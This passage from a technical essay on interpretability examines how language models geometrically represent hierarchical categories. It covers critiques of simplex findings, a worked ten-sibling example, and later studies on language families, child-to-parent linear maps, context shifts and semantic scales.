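An earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists some of the words. One nonsense category includes "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus".

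Geometry partly explains why categories form simplices. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and whitening pushes token vectors towards such an arrangement. Any k vectors also form a simplex unless they lie in fewer than k − 1 dimensions, which is extremely unlikely for a handful of random vectors in so large a space. A simplex in a plot of three or four categories is therefore no evidence that the model represents them as siblings.

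Nested word lists can also produce the right angle between parent and offset, even when the categories are meaningless. Golechha and colleagues imagine six tokens, *a* to *f*, with vectors of length one at right angles to one another. They invent a category "blegg" for *a*, *b* and *c*, and a child category "lant" for *a* alone. By the rule that Park and colleagues use for lengths, the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three token vectors. Its dot product with *a* and its squared length are both 1/3, so it is exactly at right angles to the child's offset.

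Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added the shuffled vectors and random parents in a later version. Shuffling alone left the right angles intact, as the critics' argument implies, because the child's words were still a subset of the parent's. The researchers then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. With this change, the shuffled categories had cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to zero. Nesting can't explain this difference, so the real categories have a shared component that doesn't depend on which words are sampled.

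Park also pointed out that the critics' emotion plot lacked an estimate of the vector for joy. With the critics' own word lists, the vectors for joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.68, so those two vectors were far from perpendicular. These results fit two siblings that share a component for emotion, rather than two opposite or unrelated concepts.

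Park's reply does not answer the objection to the simplex. Park said that the main contribution there was to give category vectors a length, and acknowledged that the token vectors are somewhat spread out around the corners instead of concentrated at them. The later controls support a shared parent component, but they do not show how many dimensions the siblings' offsets occupy.

### Ten siblings under one parent

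Siblings can have similar vectors even though their offsets point away from one another. Suppose a parent's vector p has length one, and each of its ten children has the vector

vᵢ = p + oᵢ

where the ten offsets oᵢ also have length one, are at right angles to p and form a simplex. The offsets add up to zero, and any two have a dot product of −1/9. For two siblings, the calculation is as follows:

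- **Dot product:** 1 from the shared parent, minus 1/9 from the offsets, which gives 8/9.
- **Squared length of each vector:** 1 from the parent plus 1 from the offset, which gives 2.
- **Cosine:** 8/9 divided by 2, or about 0.44.

The siblings therefore form a cluster when we compare their full vectors and spread apart when we subtract the parent. A readout can use both the parent and the offsets. If "poodle" is active, a dot product with p gives 1 for "dog", and dot products with the breeds' offsets give 1 for "poodle" and −1/9 for each of the other nine. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero without a bias. When only one breed is active, this readout also recovers graded values exactly.

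Park and colleagues suggest that tools such as SAEs should represent the parent and the offsets separately. The full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions, so they are harder to tell apart than the parent and the offsets.

Subtracting the siblings' average makes their ten offsets add up to zero, and ten vectors of equal length that add up to zero always have an average cosine of −1/9. Even ten unrelated categories at right angles would give this value, so it isn't evidence that training pushed the siblings apart. The cosine of 0.44 between the full vectors is more informative, because it would be close to zero for unrelated categories.

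The average cosine can't show how many dimensions the siblings use. The table compares three ways to arrange ten offsets of length one, all with the same parent.

| Arrangement of the offsets | Dimensions, including the parent | Average cosine between siblings | Cosine of the closest siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 10 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Five antipodal pairs | 6 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 3 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

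The antipodal pairs need four fewer dimensions than the simplex and still recover graded values exactly, as long as only one sibling is active. But the average cosine is identical in all three cases, and the cosine between the closest siblings is nearly the same in the first two. Finding that siblings cluster, or that their offsets point away from each other on average, is therefore compatible with anything from almost no compression to a great deal.

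A better measurement would subtract the parent's vector from each category's vector and count the independent directions that the resulting offsets span. Sampling error makes this difficult because researchers estimate each category from different words, and the errors point in unrelated directions. Ten estimated offsets would therefore seem to fill nine dimensions even if the true offsets lay on a circle. One solution is to estimate each offset twice, from separate sets of words, and count only the directions that appear both times. Repeating this with random categories of the same size would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

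### Language families

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied Park and colleagues' approach to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They estimated directions for all 28 pairs of languages, mostly from translated words that each model encodes as a single token.

Within a family, three languages formed a triangle and four formed a tetrahedron, each roughly at right angles to the direction for the whole family. Three languages therefore occupied two dimensions and four occupied three, saving one dimension, as a simplex allows. But the evidence consists of plots, and Marinov and colleagues report no comparison with random groups of words, which could form the same shapes.

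The study notes that right angles can result from whitening and the large number of dimensions, so it focuses on exceptions. Linguistically similar languages were closer together, which would not be expected in a random simplex. If some languages are much closer than others, the tetrahedron is flatter in some directions, and fewer than three dimensions might be enough to distinguish most of them. The study does not measure how much accuracy a readout would lose with fewer dimensions.

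### Linear maps from child to parent

The studies of whole categories described so far used the model's output vectors. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at intermediate layers, where names can span several tokens. They tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

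For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan", then inverted the map to find a direction for each parent. To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. They tested the maps on branches left out of training, such as Asia and Africa for places. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose the right parent for 52% of research topics, 68% of places and 93% of organisations. Swapping one parent's direction for another's also changed the model's own prediction in many cases, including 67% of places.

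The inverted maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to between 128 and 256 dimensions, depending on the model, or about 4% to 5% of its width. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used 160 dimensions at every level of every hierarchy, so the limit doesn't match the size of a sibling set. In the data on places, the levels have 168 countries, 22 regions and five continents. A simplex for the continents would take only four dimensions, so most of the 160 can't be necessary to tell them apart. The limit also stops the inversion from magnifying noise, so the best number depends partly on how noisy the map is.

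Sakata and colleagues found that the directions for parents cluster by branch, with African places near one another and Asian places in a separate group. This is consistent with a shared parent component, but the clustering alone doesn't show how many dimensions separate a cluster's members. Maps for different domains used less similar subspaces than maps within one domain, so the study offers little support for the idea that unrelated parents reuse the same dimensions for their children.

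### Concepts that move with context

A single vector per category also leaves out the effect of context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares 23 language models, representing each word as a cloud of activations from different contexts. For about 1,000 words, Hu, Niu and Varma measured how activations moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes.

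Context moved words in different directions, and the most important direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. Siblings that move differently need enough separation to remain distinguishable in every context, so a layout that works for one average vector per word may be too crowded. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved somewhat less, which could help a readout separate them, but the correlation was weak (−0.22 to −0.32).

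The relative positions of words were similar across most models. Hu and colleagues compared the models' patterns of similarity between words using a score that is 1 for identical patterns, and most pairs of models scored above 0.7 through most of their layers. The study did not measure how many dimensions any set of siblings occupies, and the number can't be inferred from these scores, because two models could match whether both spread their siblings across many dimensions or both packed them into a few.

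### Scales that share a few dimensions

Extensive sharing does appear among features that are correlated rather than mutually exclusive. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) estimated 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, in the middle layers of two Llama models. For each scale, they averaged the activation differences within ten pairs of antonyms.

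Three dimensions explained more than 45% of the variance among the scales in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. If the 32 scales had been at right angles and of equal length, three dimensions would have explained about 9%. The overlaps between scales closely matched the correlations between people's ratings of words on the same scales.

Kozlowski and Boutyline built each scale by taking differences between opposites, so finding both on one axis isn't evidence that the model stores "beautiful" and "ugly" as an antipodal pair. The scales overlap because people tend to associate qualities such as beauty and softness, which a word can have together, unlike the exclusive features in the toy networks. When the researchers pushed a word's activation towards "beautiful", the model's ratings also changed on other scales as a side effect, and the change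 was larger for scales that overlapped more with the beauty scale.
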